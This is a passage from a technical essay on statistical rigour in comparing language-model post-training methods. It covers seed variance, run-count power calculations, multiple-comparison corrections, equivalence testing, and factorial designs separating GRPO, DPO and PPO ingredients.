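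Researchers ran into this problem before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a 2018 experiment by Henderson and colleagues, who trained PPO and four other algorithms on simulated robots and changed only the seed. Scores varied so much between seeds that rankings of the algorithms were unreliable. The survey also describes a 2021 analysis of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues, in which comparing averages of five runs made a useless change look beneficial about half the time.

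### How many runs each arm needs

As with test questions, a design has 80% power when the true gap $\Delta$ is 2.80 standard errors. If the test's own error is small enough to ignore, the standard error is $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Detecting a three-point gap takes about 7 runs per arm if $\sigma$ is two points and about 44 if it is five. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs needed. Verma measured a $\sigma$ of about five points in his own work and calculates that detecting a five-point gain takes 16 runs per arm and detecting a two-point gain takes 99.

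The formula is too optimistic when $n$ is small because it treats $\sigma$ as known, whereas the researcher has to estimate it from the same few runs. A t-test accounts for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.18 for seven runs per arm, 2.78 for three and 4.30 for two. With $\sigma$ at two points, seven runs per arm give only 73% power to detect a three-point gap, and reaching 80% takes eight or nine.

The $\sigma$ in the formula should be the standard deviation between seeds. Verma points out that neither the variation between checkpoints of one run nor the uncertainty from a finite test can replace it. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates it by averaging the last few checkpoints of each run and then taking the standard deviation across runs. The averaging keeps the fluctuation between checkpoints from inflating the estimate.

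Lowering $\sigma$ is an alternative to adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, the version with 4-bit weights had about a third of the $\sigma$ of the 16-bit version, which reduced the number of runs required from 56 to about 7. Sampling more test answers per run also lowers $\sigma$, because the measured spread between runs includes the randomness of the sampled answers.

### How much scores vary in practice

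Published values of $\sigma$ differ by more than a factor of ten. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trains models on competitive programming with a GRPO variant. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) and *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) repeat GRPO runs on mathematics, and *WinDOM* (2026) repeats them on the task of locating buttons and fields on a screen. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to make a model reason in Greek. The last column shows how many runs per arm a t-test would need to detect a three-point gap with 80% power.

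| Study | Training | Runs | $\sigma$, points | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Programming, 32 billion parameters | 3 | up to 0.5 | 2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Programming, 7 billion | 3 | 0.7–1.0 | 3–4 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | GRPO, mathematics, 1.5 and 7 billion | 3 | 0.4–0.5 | 2 |
| *WinDOM* | GRPO, screen tasks, 4 billion | 3 | about 0.5 | 2 |
| *Gradient Starvation* | DrGRPO, GSM8K | 7 | 0.5 | 2 |
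| *Gradient Starvation* | Sign, GSM8K | 5 | 4.4 | about 35 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised, Greek tests, 35 billion | 3 | 4.4 | about 35 |

Many of the low values come from only three runs, which give only a very rough estimate of $\sigma$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that their estimate of 4.4 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. Ten runs would narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. The low values in *The Illusion of Diversity* are also for scores averaged over six benchmarks with 32 answers per question, and scores on a single short test would vary more.

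Scores don't always follow a bell curve either. Kirouane and Petrocheilos got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% from the same recipe, which looks more like an occasional bad run than steady fluctuation. The spread was larger than every data and recipe effect they had measured with single runs. *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which ordinary GRPO on the arithmetic game Countdown finished at 7.7% with two seeds and at 43–47% with the other two.

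The average of those four runs, 26.4%, is not close to any of them. Their standard deviation is about 22 points, so the formula would give more than 800 runs per arm. Comparing how often each arm collapses is more useful. Neither of the paper's two curriculum arms, which vary the difficulty of the problems during training, fell to 7.7% on any seed. But two collapses in four runs against none in four gives a $p$-value of 0.43 by Fisher's exact test, so even this difference could easily be chance.

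A small pilot can miss rare failures. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) notes that a ten-run pilot has a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. A researcher who estimates $\sigma$ from a pilot that missed them will plan too few runs.

An unusually good run can also distort a comparison. In *Gradient Starvation*, the Sign arm beat DrGRPO, a version of GRPO without its two normalizations, by an average of 4.1 points on GSM8K. One Sign run scored 93.6%, while the other four scored between 82.6% and 84.6%. This outlier inflates $\sigma$ so much that a t-test gives a $p$-value of about 0.11. Yet even the worst Sign run beat the best DrGRPO run, and a test that uses only the order of the twelve scores gives a $p$-value of 0.0025. Sign is therefore probably better on GSM8K under these settings, but by closer to two points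 than four. On the harder MATH-500, the ranking reversed, with DrGRPO averaging 32.3% and Sign 29.3%.

Running many seeds is practical with small models. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares GRPO with a version that filters rollouts, using 12 to 36 seeds per arm. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each run took about half an hour, so 36 runs took less than 19 hours per arm.

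### Using the same seeds in both arms

If both arms use the same seeds, the researcher can subtract their scores seed by seed, as the paired test does for questions. If the arms' scores have correlation $\rho$ across seeds, pairing multiplies the number of runs needed by $1-\rho$. The method proposed in *The Illusion of Diversity* beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The standard error of the average lead is 0.44 points if the arms are treated as independent, and 0.10 if they are paired by seed.

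Pairing doesn't always help. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant, Cue-GRPO, on AIME problems. In pass@1, Cue-GRPO led by 1.0 points on the main experiment's seed but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points on the other two. The seed that was worst for GRPO was the best for Cue-GRPO. In pass@256, Cue-GRPO led on all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The paired 95% interval for that lead is 0.8 to 6.0 points. The evidence favours Cue-GRPO when many attempts are allowed but shows no advantage for a single attempt.

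A DPO arm and a GRPO arm may gain little from a shared seed. They can train on prompts in the same order, but GRPO also samples rollouts, and DPO has no matching source of randomness.

A report should include results from every seed. The main text of *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows only one of two GRPO seeds, the one with the higher average on the paper's main measure. That measure is how consistently a model answers equivalent versions of a problem. Changing the seed moved it by 1.3 to 2.8 points, as much as the reward change the experiment was meant to test. The appendix gives results for both seeds and states that they don't establish an improvement.

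### Li's 240-run comparison

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares post-training methods in about 240 runs with shared code. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on problems from GSM8K. One part compared eight methods across model sizes, and another compared 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each. The remaining runs varied individual settings. The whole study took about 235 GPU-hours on H100s, which Li prices at roughly \$705.

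Li capped training at three epochs of 400 micro-batches. Each micro-batch held one example, and the weights changed after every eight, so a run made at most 150 updates and used at most 1,200 examples, about 16% of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. The results therefore come from short runs on little data, within the range where Wang, Verma and colleagues found that rankings changed with dataset size.

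Three of the eight methods are closely related to DPO. IPO pulls the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target, KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, and SimPO drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the response's length. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO are versions of GRPO, each with four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent, averaged over seeds where Li used several.

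| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

Li's software includes PPO among its 51 algorithms, but the paper has no PPO results. The online methods, including GRPO, were run only on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters because each run needed two GPUs, so the paper has no GRPO results for larger models.

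At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO's lead over supervised training is too large to be explained by differences between random seeds. The three SGRPO runs scored between 57.5% and 58.6%, and the three supervised runs scored between 53.9% and 55.2%. The 95% interval for the gap is about two to five percentage points. SGRPO's lead over DPO is even clearer, at 8.9 points.

SGRPO also used far more computation. Its runs took 84 minutes on two GPUs, against 14 minutes on one for supervised fine-tuning, so it used twelve times the GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and about eight times those of DPO. Li reports these figures, but the study doesn't show what the offline methods would have scored with the same budget. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO took 46 times as long as DPO and scored 1.5 points lower.

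The training data also differed. Supervised fine-tuning used the correct solutions supplied with GSM8K, while the preference pairs came from the model's own responses. Supervised fine-tuning's five-point lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters could therefore come from better solutions rather than the training method.

Li also concludes that SGRPO, which works token by token, beats GSPO, which works on whole responses, by about 18 points at this size. But the GSPO score comes from a checkpoint after the first epoch, while the SGRPO score appears to come from the end of training. The 12.6-point gap at 0.5 billion parameters is better evidence because Li marks no difference in checkpoints there.

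### When different seeds give the same run

Li's first results for the offline methods hardly varied between seeds. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456. Li traced this to the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data, which uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another one. Li's program didn't, so every run used the examples in the same order. Offline training from a fixed checkpoint has little other randomness, so the repeats were copies of one run.

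After fixing the bug, Li retrained the five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Original score | Three new seeds | New average | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 | 0.7 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 | 0.7 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 | 2.2 |

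The values of $\sigma$ here are larger than Li's because they use the usual estimate, which divides the sum of squared deviations by $n-1$, while Li divides by the number of runs, $n$. The difference is greatest for DPO at three billion parameters, where two runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li reports a $\sigma$ of 2.0 points, and the usual estimate is 2.8.

The order of the five methods stayed the same, but the gap between SimPO and DPO grew from 7.7 points to 10.4. All five original scores were above the new averages, so the first data order may have been lucky for every method. Li didn't retrain SGRPO. If its code shared the bug, its three runs differed only in their rollouts, and its $\sigma$ of 0.6 is too low. It would then be fairer to compare SGRPO with the original offline scores, which reduces its lead over DPO from 8.9 points to 6.8.

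A few inexpensive checks would catch such a bug:

- Save the identifiers of the first few batches and confirm that they differ between seeds.
- Compare the final training losses. Two runs with exactly the same loss are almost certainly one run.
- Write down everything the seed controls. In *WinDOM*, it picks the 8,000 training prompts, their order and the rollouts, so the spread between runs covers all three.
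- Run one seed twice, to see how much the result varies when nothing changes.

Researchers also need to check whether evaluation results change between machines. Chaudhry re-tested the same models at temperature zero and got identical text on the same machine. On a different machine, 6–10% of the problems changed between right and wrong, and accuracy moved by up to 2.3 points on the main test set and up to 5.0 on the harder set. If a researcher tests each run on whichever machine has a free GPU, some of the apparent variation between seeds comes from the machines.

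### The reversal between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Li claims that rankings reverse with model size. Among the offline methods, supervised fine-tuning is best and SimPO worst at 1.5 billion parameters, while SimPO is best and supervised fine-tuning worst at seven billion. Much of this reversal depends on how the test program reads the answers. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible matching looks for a number anywhere suitable in the response. The table gives accuracy in per cent under both rules, from the runs before the seed fix.

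| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B flexible | 3B strict | 3B flexible | 7B strict | 7B flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 10.7 | 62.9 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.7 | 55.6 | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

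At three billion parameters, the starting model scored 62.9% with flexible matching but only 10.7% with strict matching. Supervised fine-tuning raised the strict score by 7 points and lowered the flexible score by 19. The strict scores at this size mostly measure formatting, which undermines Li's estimate that going from three to seven billion parameters added 68 points to DPO's accuracy. With flexible matching, the increase is 42 points.

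At seven billion parameters, SimPO ranks first by the strict rule and fourth of five by the flexible one. Flexible matching evidently missed some correct SimPO answers that strict matching accepted, so it isn't simply the better rule. If an answer counts as correct whenever either rule accepts it, SimPO and DPO both score at least 85%, which makes them roughly equal, and SimPO's rise from last place is real. Supervised fine-tuning, which led at 1.5 billion parameters, comes last at seven billion under both rules. Li recognizes that formatting causes part of the reversal.

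The seven-billion results also come from only one distinct run per method, because Li trained two seeds before finding the bug and didn't repeat them at this size. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could easily come from seed variation even if $\sigma$ were only one point, but its nine-point lead over supervised fine-tuning is harder to attribute to seeds.

Model size may not have caused the change. Li used LoRA at seven billion parameters and full fine-tuning at the smaller sizes, and ran both at three billion to separate the effect of LoRA from that of size. The scores barely differed there, which Li takes as evidence that LoRA isn't responsible. But Li didn't run full fine-tuning at seven billion, so the effect of LoRA at that size is unknown. Two of the three LoRA scores at three billion, 18.04% and 6.90%, are also identical to the original full fine-tuning scores. That may be coincidence,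 but it is worth checking that these were separate runs.

Supervised fine-tuning took 14 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters, 12 minutes at three billion and about 330 minutes at seven billion. Going from three to seven billion parameters shouldn't make training take 27 times as long, so the largest models may have trained on more data or with a different setup.

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The five methods' scores had spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K, but on MATH they ranged only from 26.5% to 27.0%. Supervised fine-tuning came first, SimPO rose from last to second, and SGRPO fell from first to fourth. These ranks mean very little, because the whole range is smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.6 points. The result does support Li's broader point that an advantage on GSM8K need not carry over to harder mathematics.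 The lack of transfer is unsurprising, since training consisted of 150 updates on grade-school problems.

### Twenty versions of DPO and the problem of many tests

In the second part of the study, Li compared ordinary DPO with 19 variants, using each one's published default settings. DPO averaged 49.8% over five runs. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 53.9%, and the worst, SimPO, 38.2%. Li tested each variant against DPO with Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variances. Taken alone, ORPO's 4.1-point lead has a $p$-value of 0.013.

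But with 19 tests, some low $p$-values are likely even if no variant differs from DPO. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one $p$-value below 0.05 would be $1-0.95^{19}\approx 62\%$. These tests aren't independent because they all use the same five DPO runs, so if the DPO average happened to be low, many variants would look better at once.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, however the tests are related. With 19 tests, the threshold is 0.0026, which ORPO doesn't meet. SimPO is the only method that does, with a $p$-value below 0.0001, and it is worse than DPO.

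Holm's method has the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest $p$-value with $0.05/19$, the next with $0.05/18$ and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the reported differences, and compares the $k$-th smallest $p$-value with $0.05k/19$. Both give the same result as Bonferroni here, since the second smallest value, ORPO's 0.013, would have to be below 0.0028 for Holm and 0.0053 for Benjamini–Hochberg.

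Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of runs needed. Testing all three pairs among DPO, PPO and GRPO lowers the significance threshold to 0.0167 and takes about a third more runs per arm than a single test. Nineteen tests take almost twice as many runs per arm as a single test. This is a good reason to name one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

When many variants share one baseline, giving the baseline extra runs also helps, because its error enters every comparison. Li gave all 20 methods five runs each. Using 24 of those 100 runs for DPO and four for each variant would have reduced the standard error of the gap between each variant and DPO by about 15%, assuming equal variances.

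For 12 of the 20 methods, the variation behind the $p$-values may not come from training at all. Li mentions that each of these methods finished with exactly the same training loss on all five seeds, which suggests that the seed bug affected them. Identical models tested at temperature zero should give almost identical scores, yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds, with standard deviations from 0.6 to 5.1 points. Differences between machines, like those Chaudhry measured, might explain some of this spread, but Li doesn't give a cause.

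### What five runs could detect

Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of at least one point, or a Cohen's $d$ of 0.8 (the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation within each arm). A standard calculation for two arms with five runs each gives very different figures.

| Threshold | Power at $d=0.8$ | $d$ needed for 80% power | Runs per arm needed at $d=0.8$ |
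|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 2.0 | 26 |
| 0.0026 | 2% | 3.4 | about 49 |

The DPO runs in this part of the study had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the variants' scores are equally spread out, five runs per arm can reliably detect a gap of about 4.6 points without a correction for multiple comparisons and almost 8 points with one. A one-point gap is an effect size of only $d = 0.44$.

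ORPO's lead corresponds to a $d$ of 2.5, which is large by ordinary standards. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, but an interval that allows for 19 comparisons runs from about $-2$ to $+10$. If ORPO's true lead were exactly 4.1 points, with the variation that Li measured, the lead would reach significance under this design only about one time in five.

ORPO's lead may still be partly luck, because the best of 19 measured averages tends to overstate the true one. If all the variants were equal, with a $\sigma$ of 2.3 points, the highest of their five-run averages would exceed the true value by about 1.9 points. But ORPO has a plausible advantage, because it adds a term that imitates the preferred response, and imitation was the strongest offline approach at this size. New runs of only ORPO and DPO could test whether the lead is real, since a single planned comparison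 needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If the true lead is near four points, about five new seeds per method should usually be enough to detect it.

Li's advice that practitioners can safely stay with ordinary DPO is reasonable as a default, because no variant has proved better. But the data don't support Li's estimate that the choice of loss function changes results by only about one point. Before the seed fix, DPO, IPO and KTO were within 1.2 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters. Afterwards they spanned 3.2 points, and SimPO was more than ten points below DPO.

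### Showing that two methods are equivalent

A comparison may find no difference either because the methods are equally good or because it had too few runs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, since a small enough test can never detect a difference. Showing equivalence requires a margin chosen in advance, such as two points, and evidence that the true gap is smaller.

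The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST). The first tests whether the gap is above the lower margin, and the second tests whether it is below the upper margin, each at the 5% level. Both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margins.

*MoE-Sieve* (2026) applies TOST to two ways of fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model, one of which adapts only a quarter of the experts, using eight paired seeds. The average gap was 0.08 points on GSM8K and 0.30 on Spider, a test of writing database queries. Ordinary t-tests gave nearly the same result on both, finding no significant difference ($p$ = 0.75 and 0.77). But TOST established equivalence within one point on GSM8K and couldn't establish it even within two points on Spider, where scores varied much more between seeds.

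The same calculation applies to Li's variants. Hinge, which uses a different loss curve, averaged only 0.1 points more than DPO ($p = 0.94$). The 90% interval for the difference runs from about $-2.7$ to $+2.9$ points, so the result doesn't show equivalence even within two points. With a $\sigma$ of 2.3 points, showing equivalence within one point would take about 90 runs per method, even if the true gap were zero.

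The usual three to five seeds are almost never enough to show that two training setups are equivalent. *Equivalence testing and run-count design* reports two comparisons in which two one-sided tests (TOST) on ten matched pairs of runs showed equivalence within one point of accuracy. With only three of those ten pairs, TOST reached the same conclusion 3–7% of the time, and with five, 7–9%. Verma had to retract an early claim that 4-bit weights gave the same quality as 16-bit weights because it rested on a single seed.

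Conversely, two scores can differ detectably but by too little to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, compares 12 models' accuracy in the two languages, with an equivalence margin of ten points. Four of the models did detectably better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, so all 12 still met the definition of equivalence. At least one would not have met it with a margin of four points, which is why researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the results.

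## Which differences can be credited to the method

Suppose a GRPO arm beats a DPO arm by seven points, with enough runs and test questions to make luck an unlikely explanation. The arms may still differ in their prompts, the source of their responses, the labels, the loss and the tuning. A researcher can credit the gap to one of these only if the arms differ in nothing else, or if the experiment tests enough combinations to separate their effects.

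A good first step is to list the components of each arm. For the update, Lv and colleagues list four: a mask that switches off some updates (such as PPO's clip), the probability that each update is divided by, the advantage, and the gradient of the response's likelihood. The likelihood gradient is the same in every method they cover, so within the update only the other three can explain a difference. The researcher then adds everything outside the update, such as the prompts and the token limit.

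### Crossing two ingredients

DPO and GRPO usually differ in two large ingredients at once. DPO trains on stored responses with a preference loss, which compares two responses. GRPO trains on fresh responses with a policy-gradient loss, which weights each response by its advantage. A two-by-two design runs all four combinations on the same prompts, with the same checker. These accuracies are invented:

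| Loss | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 50% (ordinary DPO) | 56% (online DPO) |
| Policy gradient | 44% | 57% (GRPO) |

Let $Y$ be the accuracy in a cell, with $S$ or $F$ for stored or fresh responses and $P$ or $G$ for the preference or policy-gradient loss. The main effect of an ingredient is its average effect over both settings of the other one:

$$\text{freshness}=\tfrac12\big[(Y_{FP}-Y_{SP})+(Y_{FG}-Y_{SG})\big],\qquad \text{loss}=\tfrac12\big[(Y_{SG}-Y_{SP})+(Y_{FG}-Y_{FP})\big].$$

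Fresh responses add 6 points with the preference loss and 13 with the policy gradient, so their main effect is 9.5. Switching to the policy gradient costs 6 points with stored responses and gains 1 with fresh ones, for a main effect of $-2.5$. The interaction is how much the effect of one ingredient depends on the other:

$$\text{interaction}=(Y_{FG}-Y_{SG})-(Y_{FP}-Y_{SP})=13-6=7.$$

With an interaction this large, the main effects are poor summaries, and a report should give the effect in each row and column. A researcher who had run only ordinary DPO and GRPO would have seen GRPO ahead by seven points and might have credited its loss. Switching to GRPO's loss adds at most one point if the responses are changed first, and lowers the score by six points if the loss is changed first. Comparing only those two arms cannot show how much of the gain to credit to the loss and how much to the responses.

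Crossing the two factors makes good use of a small budget because every run contributes to both main effects. If each cell has $n$ runs and scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, each main effect has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The interaction has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, so detecting it takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. If $\sigma$ is two points and each cell has four runs, the smallest detectable main effect is about 2.8 points and the smallest detectable interaction is about 5.6 points.

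The combination of stored responses and a policy-gradient loss is the hardest to build. If all the rollouts come from the starting model, PPO's ratio compares the current policy with that model throughout the run, and the clip soon halts learning. Removing the clip avoids this but changes another part of the method.

### Data, reward model and algorithm

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, an influential early study by Ivison, Wang and colleagues, mostly changed one part of the training setup at a time. It started from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after supervised fine-tuning and tested each new version on 11 benchmarks in six areas, including reasoning, coding and safety. The starting model averaged 56.8%. Training it with DPO on each of 14 public preference datasets gave averages from 51.5% to 61.0%, so the choice of data alone could make the model clearly better or worse.

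They then crossed the algorithm with five of the datasets, using at most 60,908 examples from each.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7% | 57.3% | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7% | 55.9% | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8% | 57.9% | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4% | 58.7% | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0% | 62.2% | 1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average (paired t-test, $p = 0.04$). Switching the dataset from StackExchange to UltraFeedback made a larger difference, adding over four points with either algorithm. On Chatbot Arena, PPO's lead came from safety, where it scored 12.1 points higher, while DPO averaged 0.9 points higher in the other five areas.

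DPO and PPO used the same labelled pairs, but PPO also generated fresh responses, scored them with a reward model trained on those pairs, and fitted a value model. The 0.7-point difference should therefore be credited to PPO as a whole. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were much more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems, which may explain part of their lead in reasoning.

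Changing only the reward model makes the result easier to interpret. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the overall average only from 62.2% to 62.8%. Training on GSM8K's own prompts instead of general ones raised GSM8K accuracy to 62% with the large reward model, but lowered it with the small one. Testing only the small reward model would therefore have made targeted prompts look harmful.

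The starting model mattered too. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix lowered the overall score by 0.4 points for the Llama 2 model, but by 6.9 points for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The paper describes DPO as better than PPO on Llama 3, although PPO scored higher in two of three runs and fell behind only in the run with the added prompts.

### Why fresh responses help

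Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of where the responses come from. They compared an offline and an online arm, both using the IPO loss to train 770-million-parameter T5 models on four sets of human preferences, covering summaries, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. The offline arm used stored pairs of responses. In the online arm, the current policy generated both responses, and a preference model trained on the same stored pairs selected the better one.

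An 11-billion-parameter "golden" model stood in for human judges, labelling the stored pairs and evaluating the final policies on 2,048 prompts. The researchers compared checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the starting model, not at equal compute. They searched over learning rates, $\beta$ and run lengths for the offline arm but used one fixed configuration for the online arm. The online arm still generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four tasks.

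One explanation for the online arm's advantage was that it saw a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained an offline arm on them in random order. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run step for step, so shuffling changed only when the policy saw each pair. The shuffled arm did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where it came close to the online arm. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses need to be recent but not brand new.

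The offline arm still had a low win rate when the final online policy wrote all the stored pairs, so better responses didn't close the gap either. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, probably because they resembled what the policy would write early in training.

Tang and colleagues repeated the test with a loss that only imitates the better response in each pair. The online arm still led except on Chatbot Arena, but offline training on the shuffled responses now roughly matched it. The range of responses could therefore explain the gap with this loss, while with IPO their timing mattered as well. A study with one loss would have missed this interaction. The models were small and old by current standards, although the gap shrank only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. None of the tasks was mathematics.

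### Online DPO beside GRPO

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, filled three of the four cells with a newer model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. They varied how often DPO updates the model that writes its responses: never, every 100 steps, every 10, or every step. For mathematics, a checker marked the responses. DPO trained on one randomly chosen right response and one randomly chosen wrong response per prompt, while GRPO trained on all the responses to each prompt. For ordinary user requests, they trained separate models, using a learned reward model instead of the checker. The last column gives those models' win rates on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, as judged by GPT-4.

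| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC'23 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new responses every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% | – |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 81.6% |
| DPO, every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 75.2% |

Fresh responses raised DPO's accuracy by 3.2 to 5.0 points on the mathematics tests. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed accuracy by less than one point, raising it on one test and lowering it on two. Most of GRPO's lead over ordinary DPO in mathematics therefore seems to come from fresh responses. Refreshing them every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step, so researchers can generate responses in large, efficient batches. This result agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding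 about slight shuffling.

The near-tie doesn't prove that the losses are equally good, because the published errors cover 50 sampled answers per question and not repeated training.

The chat results are less even. Online DPO beat GRPO by 7.9 points on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it led by 3.7 points with one GPT-4 version as the judge and trailed by 3.9 with another. The two setups also differed in more than the loss. DPO used only the best and worst responses in each group, while GRPO used the reward model's score for every response.

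Lanchantin and colleagues did not test GRPO on stored responses because they considered the theory for doing so unclear, and Tang and colleagues avoided PPO's loss for a similar reason. The published results therefore can't show whether GRPO depends on fresh responses more than DPO does.

A short derivation, given in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), helps explain why online DPO and GRPO can perform so similarly. Suppose a group of $G$ rollouts has $m$ right answers and $n$ wrong ones, with rewards of 1 and 0. The mean reward is $m/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{mn}/G$, so each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{n/m}$ and each wrong one $-\sqrt{m/n}$. Let $s$ be the gradient of a response's log-probability, and $\bar s^+$ and $\bar s^-$ its averages over the right and wrong answers. Without clipping or a KL penalty, GRPO moves the policy along

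$$\frac1G\Big(m\sqrt{\tfrac nm}\;\bar s^+-n\sqrt{\tfrac mn}\;\bar s^-\Big)=\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{G}\,\big(\bar s^+-\bar s^-\big).$$

The difference $\bar s^+-\bar s^-$ is also the average of $s^+-s^-$ over every pair of one right and one wrong answer. DPO moves the policy along $w\,(s^+-s^-)$ for each of its pairs. Both methods therefore push the policy toward right answers and away from wrong ones, and differ only in their positive weights. GRPO's weight depends on how many rollouts succeed (0.50 when four of eight are right, 0.33 when seven are). DPO's weight $w$ depends on how well the policy already ranks the pair.

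The match holds only for right-or-wrong rewards and whole responses, without GRPO's division by length. Even then, the two methods aren't interchangeable, because different weights produce different updates and stored pairs can differ greatly from current rollouts. Li cites Wu and colleagues (2025) for the theoretical equivalence of GRPO and DPO, and treats GRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5 billion parameters as partial evidence against it. But those two arms also differed in compute and in how fresh their responses were, so GRPO could lead even if the two losses are very similar.

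If most of the gain comes from the contrast between right and wrong answers, small groups should be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites a paper, *It Takes Two*, in which groups of two rollouts matched groups of 16. The guide adds that this works best when the policy succeeds 30–70% of the time. At a success rate of 5%, a group of two gives no signal about 90% of the time. The guide also estimates that the smaller groups make training four times as fast, reasoning that generation takes 60% of the time. But cutting generation time to an eighth would make training only 2.1 times as fast, unless updates also take less time.

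### Is it GRPO or its data?

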